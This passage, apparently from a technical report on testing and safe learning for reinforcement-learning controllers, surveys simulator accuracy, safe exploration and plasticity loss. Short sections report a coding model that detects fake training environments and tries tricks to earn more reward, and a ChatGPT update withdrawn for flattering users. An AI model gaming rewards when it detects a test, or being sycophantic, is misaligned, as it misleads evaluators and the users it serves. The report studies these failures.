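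A pumping station has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, so this win rate is a poor guide to how often a pump policy would fail. Even so, KataGo had an excellent record over a huge number of games, and those games had not exposed a serious weakness. For anyone who approves updates, the attempted repair also shows that a new version can pass tests based on the last failure and still have another weakness that is just as serious.

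### How well simulators predict real results

Researchers usually measure a simulator's accuracy by the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the scores plotted against each other form a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A simulator can have a high correlation and still give the wrong failure rate. For example, a simulator that overstated every policy's success rate by exactly 20 percentage points would have a correlation of 1.

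Researchers can correlate simulated and real scores across several policies to test whether the simulator identifies the better ones. To test whether it predicts where a particular policy will struggle, they need to correlate that policy's results across situations.

Most recent studies compare policies for robot arms. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated scenes automatically from videos of real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in 11,800 simulated runs, using three existing simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM), and in 1,115 real runs.

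Two other studies matched individual real trials with simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and recreated each object in a simulator (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes (*Sim2Val*). They also tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

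| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Several policies, average over seven tasks | 0.91 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Five policies in REALM | 0.79 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Five policies in VLA-Arena | 0.73 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Five policies in SIMPLER | 0.40 |
| Luo and colleagues | One driving policy across road scenes | Above 0.9 |
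| Badithela and colleagues | One robot arm policy across objects | 0.72 |
| Badithela and colleagues | A second arm policy across objects and four starting positions | 0.59 |
| Badithela and colleagues | The second policy without the hardest starting position | −0.05 |
| Luo and colleagues | One walking policy across commanded velocities | 0.07 |

The correlations across policies are mostly high but imprecise. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.99. More trials help, up to a point. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, ranked eight policies in nearly the same order as a leaderboard of real trials, and the match improved with more trials.

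Results within a single policy vary much more. In the study by Badithela and colleagues, the simulator correctly predicted that one starting position was harder than the others, but it could not predict the differences among the remaining positions. The driving result is the most encouraging, although the simulator reconstructed scenes that the same policy had already driven through, which gave it an advantage. The driving study measured only the distance to the nearest vehicle and how well the car kept to the centre of its lane, so it did not test whether the simulator could predict crashes.

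The walking robot is the only case in the table that clearly involves reinforcement learning, since most of the arm policies learned by imitating demonstrations. It also has nearly the lowest correlation. One result is too little to show that reinforcement learning is the cause, but there is reason to expect a problem, because training in a simulator rewards whatever works there, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. Testing in the same simulator would count that behaviour as success.

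Simulators can also mislead testers about a policy's weak points. In *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects reduced real-world performance most. In VLA-Arena, changing the scene's layout reduced performance most, and SIMPLER did not test unfamiliar objects. A team that relied on either simulator might work on the wrong weakness.

### Adjusting the policy to suit the simulator

A policy may do badly in a simulator only because the images look slightly artificial. Some researchers therefore train the policy briefly on simulated data before testing it there. In *A Practical Recipe*, this raised REALM's average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88.

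*PolaRiS* (2025) reports that its simulator predicts real results well in unfamiliar scenes. Ranawaka and colleagues found a correlation more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS than for their own simulator, but they tested the policies without the brief extra training that PolaRiS uses, which may explain the disagreement.

The extra training creates a problem for a safety case unless engineers deploy the adjusted version, because the results apply only to the adjusted weights.

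### Predicting the size of the error

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still get their success rates wrong. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but scores were slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that simulated success followed the real trend during training even where the rates differed. In one task, the simulated and real success rates both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000. Such a simulator can help engineers decide when to stop training, but they can't rely on it to check whether the policy meets a required success rate.

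Badithela and colleagues correct for the simulator's error with a few real trials. Suppose a policy succeeds with 80% of 1,000 simulated objects. Engineers then test 60 of those objects on the real robot, and its success rate is 10 percentage points lower than in the simulator for the same 60. The corrected estimate is therefore 70%. The method also gives an error range that is valid however inaccurate the simulator is, provided the objects are a random sample of those the robot will encounter.

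The saving was modest. Simulation replaced 20–25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.59 or 0.72, and none when it was −0.05. Luo and colleagues explain why with a formula for a similar method. If ρ is the correlation, n the number of matched trials and k the number of extra simulated ones, simulation multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

With unlimited simulation, this becomes 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, adding simulation is then equivalent to running about five times as many real trials. At 0.6 it is equivalent to running only about 1.6 times as many, and at 0.07 it adds almost nothing.

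These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that an average may not capture safety concerns. None of these studies tested whether a simulator can predict failures as rare as one in a thousand, and their tens or hundreds of real trials were too few to test this.

### Predicting driving from recorded data

Some developers of self-driving cars test a policy without a simulator by comparing its actions with those of a human driver in recorded data. The policy's mistakes don't change what happens next in the recording, so a small steering error that would gradually take the car out of its lane may hardly affect the score.

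*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared such scores with how 82 driving models then drove in a simulated city. Two measures earlier researchers had designed to predict driving success correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that combines progress and traffic violations. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. In tests with small real vehicles, this weighting usually helped, though not for every measure.

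*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a much better match for a score based on short simulations in which other traffic does not react. The score's ranking of eight methods had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from full simulated drives. The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, against 0.83 for the progress part, so a good overall prediction can depend more on progress than on safety. The collision part may still predict collisions, because the full drives also penalised slowness.

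### Evidence from deployed systems

A policy may also behave differently in a test than in real use if something in its input distinguishes the two. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. Cursor therefore makes its training environments as similar as possible to users' computers. Cassano gives no figures for how common the problem is or how much it affects test results.

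A policy can behave differently in tests than in operation without anything like human awareness. If simulated water demand is always smoother than real demand, a pump policy could learn one response to smooth demand and another to jagged demand. Tests with smooth demand would then check only the first response.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in offline evaluations and that a small group of users had liked it, but that it had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy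 in check.

The tests may have measured what they were designed to measure quite accurately, but they did not cover flattery. The trial with live users did not catch it either, because people can enjoy being flattered. Some expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable scores and released it anyway.

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer safety record. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a Fortune article from November 2026, the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That is enough driving to measure injury crashes well, although the result depends on matching the human drivers to the same kinds of roads and conditions. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because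 270 million miles would be slightly short of the RAND figure even without a single death, and Waymo changed its software during that period.

In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A system can therefore have a low average injury rate and still have a serious weakness in one kind of situation.

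Neither fact shows how well Waymo's tests predict safety, because the injury rate was measured in operation and would have to be compared with a forecast made before deployment. Waymo's researchers have published work on training driving policies by reinforcement learning, but public information does not show how much of the deployed system's driving comes from it. Waymo's record is therefore only indirect evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

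### What would settle the question

Developers could register their predictions before deployment and compare them with what happens. A waterworks might predict one to four days of low water in the first two years, file the prediction with a regulator, and keep the policy fixed for the whole period. The prediction would have to define what counts as a failure and state the conditions it covers, so that nobody could reinterpret it afterwards.

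One station's result would prove little, but regulators could combine results from many. If 20 developers each gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true result, about 18 of the ranges should be correct. If the developers had judged their uncertainty correctly and the deployments were independent, 15 or fewer ranges would be correct only about 4% of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that their tests made them overconfident.

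Developers should also list the kinds of failure they expect. If most failures in service were on the list, better estimates of known risks would improve safety. Otherwise, more of the same tests would achieve little, and engineers would have a stronger case for safety filters and close monitoring.

Developers do not deploy policies that fail their tests, so this comparison would not show how many of the rejected policies would have been safe. Running those policies without letting them control the pumps would show which actions they propose, but not what those actions would have caused. It would also take years to record enough deaths and other very rare events to compare, so regulators would have to judge the tests mainly on less serious failures and decide how well those predict the worst ones.

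## Can safety be guaranteed while a system is still learning?

Even perfect tests of a fixed policy would not show whether a system can be safe while its weights are changing. Some researchers argue that nobody can guarantee safety during learning. To learn, a system has to take actions whose results are uncertain, and some results, such as a crash, are irreversible. Nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that starts with no prior knowledge, because no test can tell the disastrous actions from the useful ones before the system tries them.

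The argument is valid, but no engineer would connect a learner with no prior knowledge to real pumps. The practical questions are how much knowledge a guarantee requires and whether engineers have it.

### Why a learner that knows nothing cannot be safe

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is extremely good, the other is extremely bad, and nothing distinguishes them. Suppose a pump controller has two unlabelled switches, A and B. In one waterworks, A opens a second supply main and B drains the tank. In another, the switches are reversed. The controller's sensor readings are the same in both places until it uses a switch, so it must behave the same way in both. If it tries A first with probability p, it will drain the tank in the second waterworks with at least that probability. A better algorithm would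 not help, because the controller has no data showing which switch is safe before it uses one.

A learner can rely on using neither switch only if somebody already knows that doing so is safe. Liaw and Plaut assume that their learner can always abstain without penalty. A delivery robot can often stop where it is, but an aircraft can't, and a waterworks that leaves its pumps off will eventually run out of water.

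A fixed policy that uses switch A is no safer than a learner that tries it. Safety cases for fixed policies also rely on prior knowledge, for example that the simulator resembles the real plant.

### Does learning require risky actions?

A controller can learn some things without risk. It can learn how much water a new housing estate uses by reading the flow meter, whichever pump is running. It can also learn from logs, a simulator or the choices of human operators. It needs to take an action with an uncertain result only to find out what that action does, for example running a repaired pump to measure how much water it delivers.

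Refusing every action not known to be safe can stop a system from improving. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers cases where learning everything about the known safe actions would not reveal whether any other action is safe. In those cases, a learner that must be safe on every round can never go beyond the actions it started with. If a better action would save €3 a day, the learner forgoes that saving for as long as it runs.

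A learner that keeps improving may have to violate safety constraints along the way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) proves that if an algorithm's average loss of reward always shrinks towards zero, in the worst case its safety violations grow at least in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. At this rate, violations become rarer over time, but running the system four times as long doubles the total.

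Suppose a system makes 10 decisions a second and explores by making 1% of them at random. In one state in 10,000, one of its five actions is catastrophic. The expected number of catastrophes an hour is

10 × 3,600 × 0.01 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 = 0.0072

or one every 139 hours.

| Set-up | Catastrophes an hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% random decisions | 0.0072 | 139 hours |
| 0.01% random decisions | 0.000072 | 1.6 years |
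| 1% random decisions, with a filter that catches 99.9% of catastrophic actions | 0.0000072 | 16 years |

Aviation's usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about seven million times lower than the first figure. If the system met this target by exploring less, it could make only one random decision every 2.3 years and would learn almost nothing from exploration.

The calculation assumes that a single wrong action is enough to cause a catastrophe. At 10 decisions a second, the next decision can often correct a bad one, so the real risk may be much lower. But the calculation also leaves out mistakes in the 99% of decisions that the learned policy makes.

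### When a mistake cannot be undone

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that a system can recover from every mistake, so exploration may be inefficient but does not end in disaster. Such a system is called *ergodic*, meaning that some policy can get it from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems are not ergodic and would break before they had explored enough. A model helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash.

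They therefore call a plan δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the system, it can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. A beginner flying a model helicopter does something similar by keeping it low enough to land safely if the motor stops.

To return reliably, a robot needs to know which path is safe, not just that a safe path exists. Suppose there are two paths out of a valley, one that leads back and one that ends at a cliff. If each path is equally likely to be the safe one, the robot has only a 50% chance of returning, even though a safe path certainly exists.

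Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every large problem. They instead use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Every plan that meets it is safe, but it also excludes some safe plans. Their algorithm could then explore maps of up to 50 by 100 squares. Its prior belief about how the system behaves has to link different places, so that the slope of one square is evidence about the next. Otherwise the robot could learn that a square is dangerous only by entering it.

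*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested this idea, both whole and with each part removed, on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain. The full method explored over 80% of the area that a rover could safely reach. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck in a place with no safe way out. A version that checked whether the rover could return, but not whether the ground was safe, treated every square as reachable.

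Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It applies to agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost many other abilities too. The proof assumes that the environment never offers an endless run of almost perfect rewards.

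Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problem is fundamental and will not disappear as AI advances. That is true of agents with such an ambitious goal, but a pump controller only has to work well at one waterworks, and its engineers can rule out most actions before it starts.

### What prior knowledge makes possible

Earlier algorithms allowed total constraint violations to grow with the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that violations can be zero, with as high a probability as engineers choose, if they know a strictly safe policy, meaning one that stays below the cost limit with some margin. If they know only that such a policy exists, total violations can still stay below a fixed bound however long learning continues.

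Liaw and Plaut explain why the margin matters. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 minutes of low water a day and the known policy averages 15. An untested policy can be no worse than low all day, or 1,440 minutes. If the controller runs the untested policy on a fraction p of days, the average stays within the limit as long as

15 × (1 − p) + 1,440 × p ≤ 25

which allows about one day in 142. Like any limit on an average, this suits only harm that operators can occasionally tolerate. If the possible harm has no upper limit, this reasoning allows no experiments at all.

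Wachi (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Systems*, writes that safety at every step requires giving the agent some prior knowledge, and distinguishes several kinds:

- Controllers that return the system to its starting point can work in a laboratory, but not for a planetary rover.
- Engineers may know which states are unsafe and part of how the system moves. A drone's designers might know that tilting by more than 50 degrees is dangerous without knowing all the details of its motion.
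- Engineers may know that similar states are similarly safe, much as SafeOpt assumes about similar settings.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a system can be safe at all times while it learns how its actions affect its state, but this proof too requires a known safe set to start from.

A human expert can supply knowledge during learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They first prove that access to a mentor is not enough on its own, because in the worst case a learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

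The proof divides situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the learner find the right action in another. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, and a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 4,000. A learner that asks 100 questions in 100,000 decisions has to guess in at least 900 groups. The small risks from its mistakes add up, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

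The learner can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. In one algorithm, the learner asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and at random intervals. Over time, the share of decisions it asks about approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor's.

The learner's reliance on the mentor may fall very slowly. If the learner takes four measurements as inputs, the upper limit on the share of decisions it refers to the mentor is 1/T^(1/18) after T decisions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. After a year of making one decision a minute, it could still be referring about half of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn a high reward.

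The argument from exploration and irreversibility therefore proves that guarantees need prior knowledge, but not that they are impossible. The table below lists the knowledge each method requires.

| Method | What it promises | How strongly | What engineers must know beforehand | Hardware tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Average cost near the limit after each update | Up to an allowed excess, which can be large | A starting policy within the limit; accurate estimates of cost | None in the original study |
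| SafeOpt | Every trial is safe | With a chosen probability | A safe setting; how fast safety can change; a bound on complexity | A robot, in the 2016 extension |
| Rover algorithm of Murali and colleagues | Every state visited is safe | With a chosen probability, for the whole run | A safe start; exactly where each move leads; how sharply safety can change | None; simulation on real terrain data |
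| SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues | Average cost within the limit in every episode | With a chosen probability | A cautious policy; limits on how the system can behave | Race car, five runs |
| Shield computed from a model | No unsafe state | Certain if the model is right | Every safety-relevant thing the system can do | None in the original study |
| Predictive filter of Gronauer and colleagues | Every planned state is within the limits | Only if the learned models cover real behaviour | A safe backup controller and data from it | None |
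| AutoSafe, by Cao and colleagues | The system stays where the backup controller can keep it safe | Certain if the model is right | A model good enough to design the backup controller and its safe set | Cart-pole, three runs |
| SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues | No action labelled unsafe on the old task | Certain if the policy always takes its most probable action | A complete list of risky situations and their safe actions | None; grid games |
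| Asking a mentor, by Plaut and colleagues | Total extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero | On average, over a long time | A safe mentor; a simple class of policies that includes the mentor's | None; theory only |

Guarantees that hold with certainty require a correct model or a complete list, and those that tolerate more uncertainty mostly limit an average. None of these methods gives a strong guarantee about every step when prior knowledge is weak.

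### What deep networks add

Proofs of safety at every step mostly cover small or simple systems. In deep networks, as in the toy pump controller, a single update can also change behaviour in situations the update was not based on.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this effect on Atari video games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). With DoubleDQN, a common algorithm, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of recorded situations. In a store of a million situations, that would be about 90,000 changes from an update that used only 32 recorded steps. The researchers asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of preferred actions, and the median answer was 1,000.

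These changes did not show up in the game score. On *Pong*, each update still changed about 5% of the agent's preferred actions after performance had levelled off. Far fewer changed when Schaul and colleagues trained only a linear model instead of the deep network, which suggests that depth is an important cause.

These changes are also a form of exploration. In many of the games, the agent still learned well without random actions because its preferences changed so often. A system would therefore keep exploring even if the random share in the earlier calculation were set to zero.

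The 9% figure probably overstates the problem for some controllers. DoubleDQN always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so when two estimates are close, a tiny change in them can change the action. Widening the gaps between the estimates substantially reduced these changes. Methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization also limit how much an update can change the policy on average, though not in every situation.

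Over many updates, a network can also forget how to behave safely in situations that are missing from its new data. This happened in the Frozen Lake experiments by Anisimov and colleagues. Penalising changes to important weights helped in those experiments, but a strong enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Engineers can also mix old records into each update if they know which old situations still matter.

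*Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO. When they changed the floor's friction every two million steps, PPO did well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. Averaged over 30 runs, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. For safety, this is more worrying than a failure to adapt, because a policy that had learned to walk stopped working even though its environment hadn't changed.

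How soon such a collapse might happen depends on how often the system makes decisions. At 10 decisions a second, a system reaches 20 million steps in 23 days. A pumping station that makes one decision a minute would take 38 years, so it might never reach that point.

Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by combining *continual backpropagation*, which repeatedly gives new random weights to a few little-used units, with a slight penalty on large weights. But *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown, so engineers cannot easily check beforehand whether a network will lose plasticity.

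In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to simulated robots' observations and actions. On harder tasks, the noise sped up plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn, but on easier ones it could help preserve that ability. In the hardest settings, failure came mainly from unstable estimates of future reward rather than plasticity loss.

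They found that periodically resetting the networks to random weights helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. In live use, however, each reset would put an untrained policy in control. At their interval of 200,000 steps, that would happen about every five and a half hours for a system making 10 decisions a second. Some methods keep several networks and reset one at a time, so a trained one could stay in control, but each handover would be an update that needs its own safety evidence.

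Reducing exploration may not be a simple solution either. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the amount of random variation in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity, or ability to keep learning, it loses. Engineers who reduce exploration for safety should therefore check whether the system can still learn.

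### Violations measured during learning

Tests of a finished policy do not measure any harm it caused while learning. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Its developers recommended measuring the average rate of unsafe behaviour throughout training as well as the final policy's performance. They found that simple Lagrangian methods kept closer to the limit on unsafe behaviour than Constrained Policy Optimization did, contrary to earlier results.

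The limit itself was not strict. It allowed a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot that trains for 10 million steps exactly at the limit spends 250,000 of them in an unsafe state.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, some of them from Safety Gym. Each method started from a cautious policy trained with slightly wrong physics, then continued learning with the correct physics. SOOPER's highest cost during learning stayed within the limit on all five tasks, while the three other methods sometimes exceeded it. Each cost was an average over 128 runs, so one very bad run could have gone unnoticed.

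In the cart-pole experiments by Cao and colleagues, reward was a poor indicator of safety. Six methods earned nearly the same return, between 474 and 479, but averaged from 0 to 99 violations. The method with the highest return had no safety mechanism and averaged 74 violations.

An average can also hide how uneven the runs were. AdaLam, one of the six methods, blends a learned controller with a safe one. It averaged 39.8 violations over five runs, with a standard deviation of 89.0. Those two numbers are possible only if one run had all 199 violations and the other four had none. If one run in five has violations, a test of three runs will miss the problem about half the time.

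Hardware studies are still small. The race car studies by Wendl et al. and by Vignola et al. and the cart-pole study by Cao et al. include only eleven runs in total, all reported as safe. Even if all eleven had come from one system, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. These experiments show that deep networks can learn on real machines without obvious harm, but they are far too small to support a claim about rare disasters.

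### What would settle the question for a given use

Operators first have to decide which harms they cannot undo. At the pumping station, they can recover from a few minutes of water slightly below three metres, but not from an empty tank during a fire. Limiting violations on average may be enough for the low water level, but preventing an empty tank requires a guarantee that holds at every step.

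Engineers then need to test the assumptions behind the guarantee. If a proof assumes a maximum rate at which the tank can drain, they can compare that rate with records of burst mains and with the largest flow the pipes can carry. They should also check that the proof covers the program they will run, because several methods replace the proven algorithm with neural networks.

Engineers can test the whole learning process in a simulator, as well as individual policies. Each trial would start with the first policy and let it learn for a simulated year with new weather, faults and random seeds. If the tank never empties in 3,000 such trials, they can be 95% confident that it would empty in fewer than one simulated year in 1,000. In separate trials, they should break the assumptions on purpose, for example with a pump that delivers 20% less water than the model predicts or a sensor that reads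 10 centimetres too high. If a small error empties the tank, the guarantee is too fragile to use.

In live use, operators can compare near misses with the simulator's predictions. If it predicts two dips a year below three metres and the station has ten in three months, they should stop the learning and restore the last approved weights. If nobody can identify a safe policy to start from, the system should not learn on the real pumps.

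## Does a fixed policy become less safe as conditions change?

A waterworks that freezes its pump policy avoids the hazards of learning in operation, but the town it serves keeps changing. If those changes only make the policy waste electricity, operators have little reason to let a system learn on the real pumps. But freezing the policy is also risky if the changes gradually make it dangerous.

### How a safe policy can become unsafe

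Suppose a fixed policy lets the water level in a tank fall to four metres before the evening peak, then runs the largest pump for the four hours of the peak. The town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and the pump delivers 460, so the tank loses 160 cubic metres. If one metre of depth holds 200 cubic metres, the level falls by 0.8 metres, to 3.2 metres.

Some years later, the pump has worn and delivers only 440. The tank now loses 240 cubic metres and ends the evening at 2.8 metres, below the limit, although the policy has not changed. A system that had learned to start the peak at 4.5 metres would end it at 3.3. A fixed policy would do the same if its designers had allowed for a worn pump from the start, but it would have required some extra pumping in the early years.

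A change in conditions can make a fixed policy safer, as when a factory closes and demand falls. When a change makes the policy less safe, the best remedy depends on how fast the change happens. The table starts from the new pump and compares a policy that engineers retrain every three months with one that updates every night.

| Change | Time until the tank can fall below three metres | Retraining every three months | Learning every night |
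|---|---|---|---|
| The pump loses 2% of its output a year | About 13 months | In time | Probably in time |
| New housing adds 20 cubic metres an hour to peak demand over two months | About one month | Possibly too late | Probably in time |
| A main bursts as the peak begins and loses 100 cubic metres an hour | About an hour and a half | Too late | Too late |

Learning in operation has a clear safety advantage over retraining only in the case of the new housing, and a waterworks usually hears about new housing long before anyone moves in. The advantage would matter more for a change that nobody announces, such as a leak that grows over several weeks. A burst main requires a backup controller or a policy that can already respond to it.

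### The case for never ceasing to learn

Reinforcement learning traditionally aims to find the best policy and then stop. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with continual reinforcement learning, in which the system keeps adapting indefinitely.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should keep learning after deployment. The real world is usually too complicated for any policy to represent fully or any training period to cover, so no fixed policy is best in every situation. If a system still receives a reward after deployment, it can use that reward to keep improving.

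They identify four kinds of change, all of which could occur at the pumping station:

- The controller's own actions change its surroundings, as when it favours one pump and wears it out.
- Outside conditions change with the seasons, ageing equipment or new customers.
- The goals change, for example if a regulator raises the required reserve from three metres to four.
- Situations arise that training never included.

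They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a program that has completely solved draughts and has nothing left to learn. Their argument also does not apply where the reward is missing or unreliable.

They answer the objection that a thoroughly tested fixed policy is safer by arguing that fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and that both carry risks. They cite the research on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that safety requires adaptation. But much of that research, including the work of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Alshiekh and colleagues, is about how to keep a learner from doing harm and does not test whether a fixed policy would have done more harm.

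The argument is also about reward, and it extends to safety only if the reward reveals a danger before the danger does serious damage. This is plausible for a slowly wearing pump, because the evening level falls a little further each month, but not for a burst main in a heatwave. A controller that has never experienced one has no reward from which to learn about it, however long it has run.

Behdin and colleagues illustrated their case with a simulation called Rusting Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright while friction in the joint grows. One agent updated its policy throughout 250,000 steps, while another used frozen copies of that policy, taken every 30,000 steps. The frozen copies eventually did as well as the learning agent when friction stayed constant, but fell behind when it grew, because a policy trained at low friction had not learned the stronger pushes needed later.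 The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

The experiment clearly shows that a fixed policy can lose performance, but it did not measure harm. Its learner used a simple linear model, which is less prone than a deep network to the forgetting and loss of plasticity described earlier. The change in conditions was also steady and visible in the reward, which makes it easier for a learner to adapt.

The two sides are closer in practice than their broad claims suggest. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. They also count periodic retraining as continual learning if the system triggers it. They reject having to wait for a person to notice the problem and start retraining.

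### One lifetime and no second attempt

A system that learns for twenty years needs hyperparameters that work throughout that time. Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by running each candidate setting for the whole length of the experiment and keeping the best. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *lifetime tuning* and argue that it is incompatible with continual learning. For example, a waterworks cannot run its station for twenty years with one learning rate, then go back and try another.

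One proposal is to tune on only the first k percent of the system's life. Researchers test every setting over that period, choose the best, and then run the system from start to finish without further adjustment. For a controller with a twenty-year life, 1% would be 73 days, so a trial that began in March would end before summer.

An earlier version of the work, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the results for two common deep learning algorithms, DQN and SAC:

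| Task | What changes | Share of life used for tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling objects (DQN) | Two inputs swap places every 10,000 steps | 1% of 10 million steps | Performance collapsed after the tuning period |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (DQN) | Nothing | 1% of 10 million steps | Performance collapsed after the tuning period |
| Collecting items in an endless grid (DQN) | Some rewards reverse every 150,000 steps | 20% of 1.5 million steps | Better at first, worse over the whole life |
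| Four-legged robot (SAC) | The task switches from walking to running halfway | 1% of 1 million steps | Learned to walk faster, then hardly learned to run |

Short trials favour settings that make the agent learn fast. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the agent's life selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning on all of it. In the pole task, the short trial selected a setting that makes the agent act at random 1% of the time instead of 10%. With such settings, the agent improves quickly at first, but its learning later becomes unstable or stops.

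Techniques for preserving a network's ability to learn often helped, but none was reliable on every task. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did consistently well on the pole task but poorly in the endless grid. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values worked best in the grid but made the walking robot perform worse. The 2025 version reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, but that those designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning was limited. Experiments that use lifetime tuning therefore can't show which algorithm would keep working in real use.

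These results weaken the safety case for learning in operation. The learner got worse at the pole task even though the environment did not change. A policy frozen after the tuning period might have kept balancing the pole, but the experiment did not test one. With a fixed policy, the hyperparameters have no further effect once training ends.

Engineers could tune a learner on many simulated lifetimes, but only for changes they thought to simulate. They could also adjust its settings while it operates, but they would need to know which settings suit the new conditions. When Coblin and colleagues tried to determine this from a real water plant's records, their models became unreliable after several months of change.

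### Detecting drift and retraining

Engineers who prefer a fixed policy can still watch for changing conditions, restrict what the policy controls, and replace it with a retrained version.

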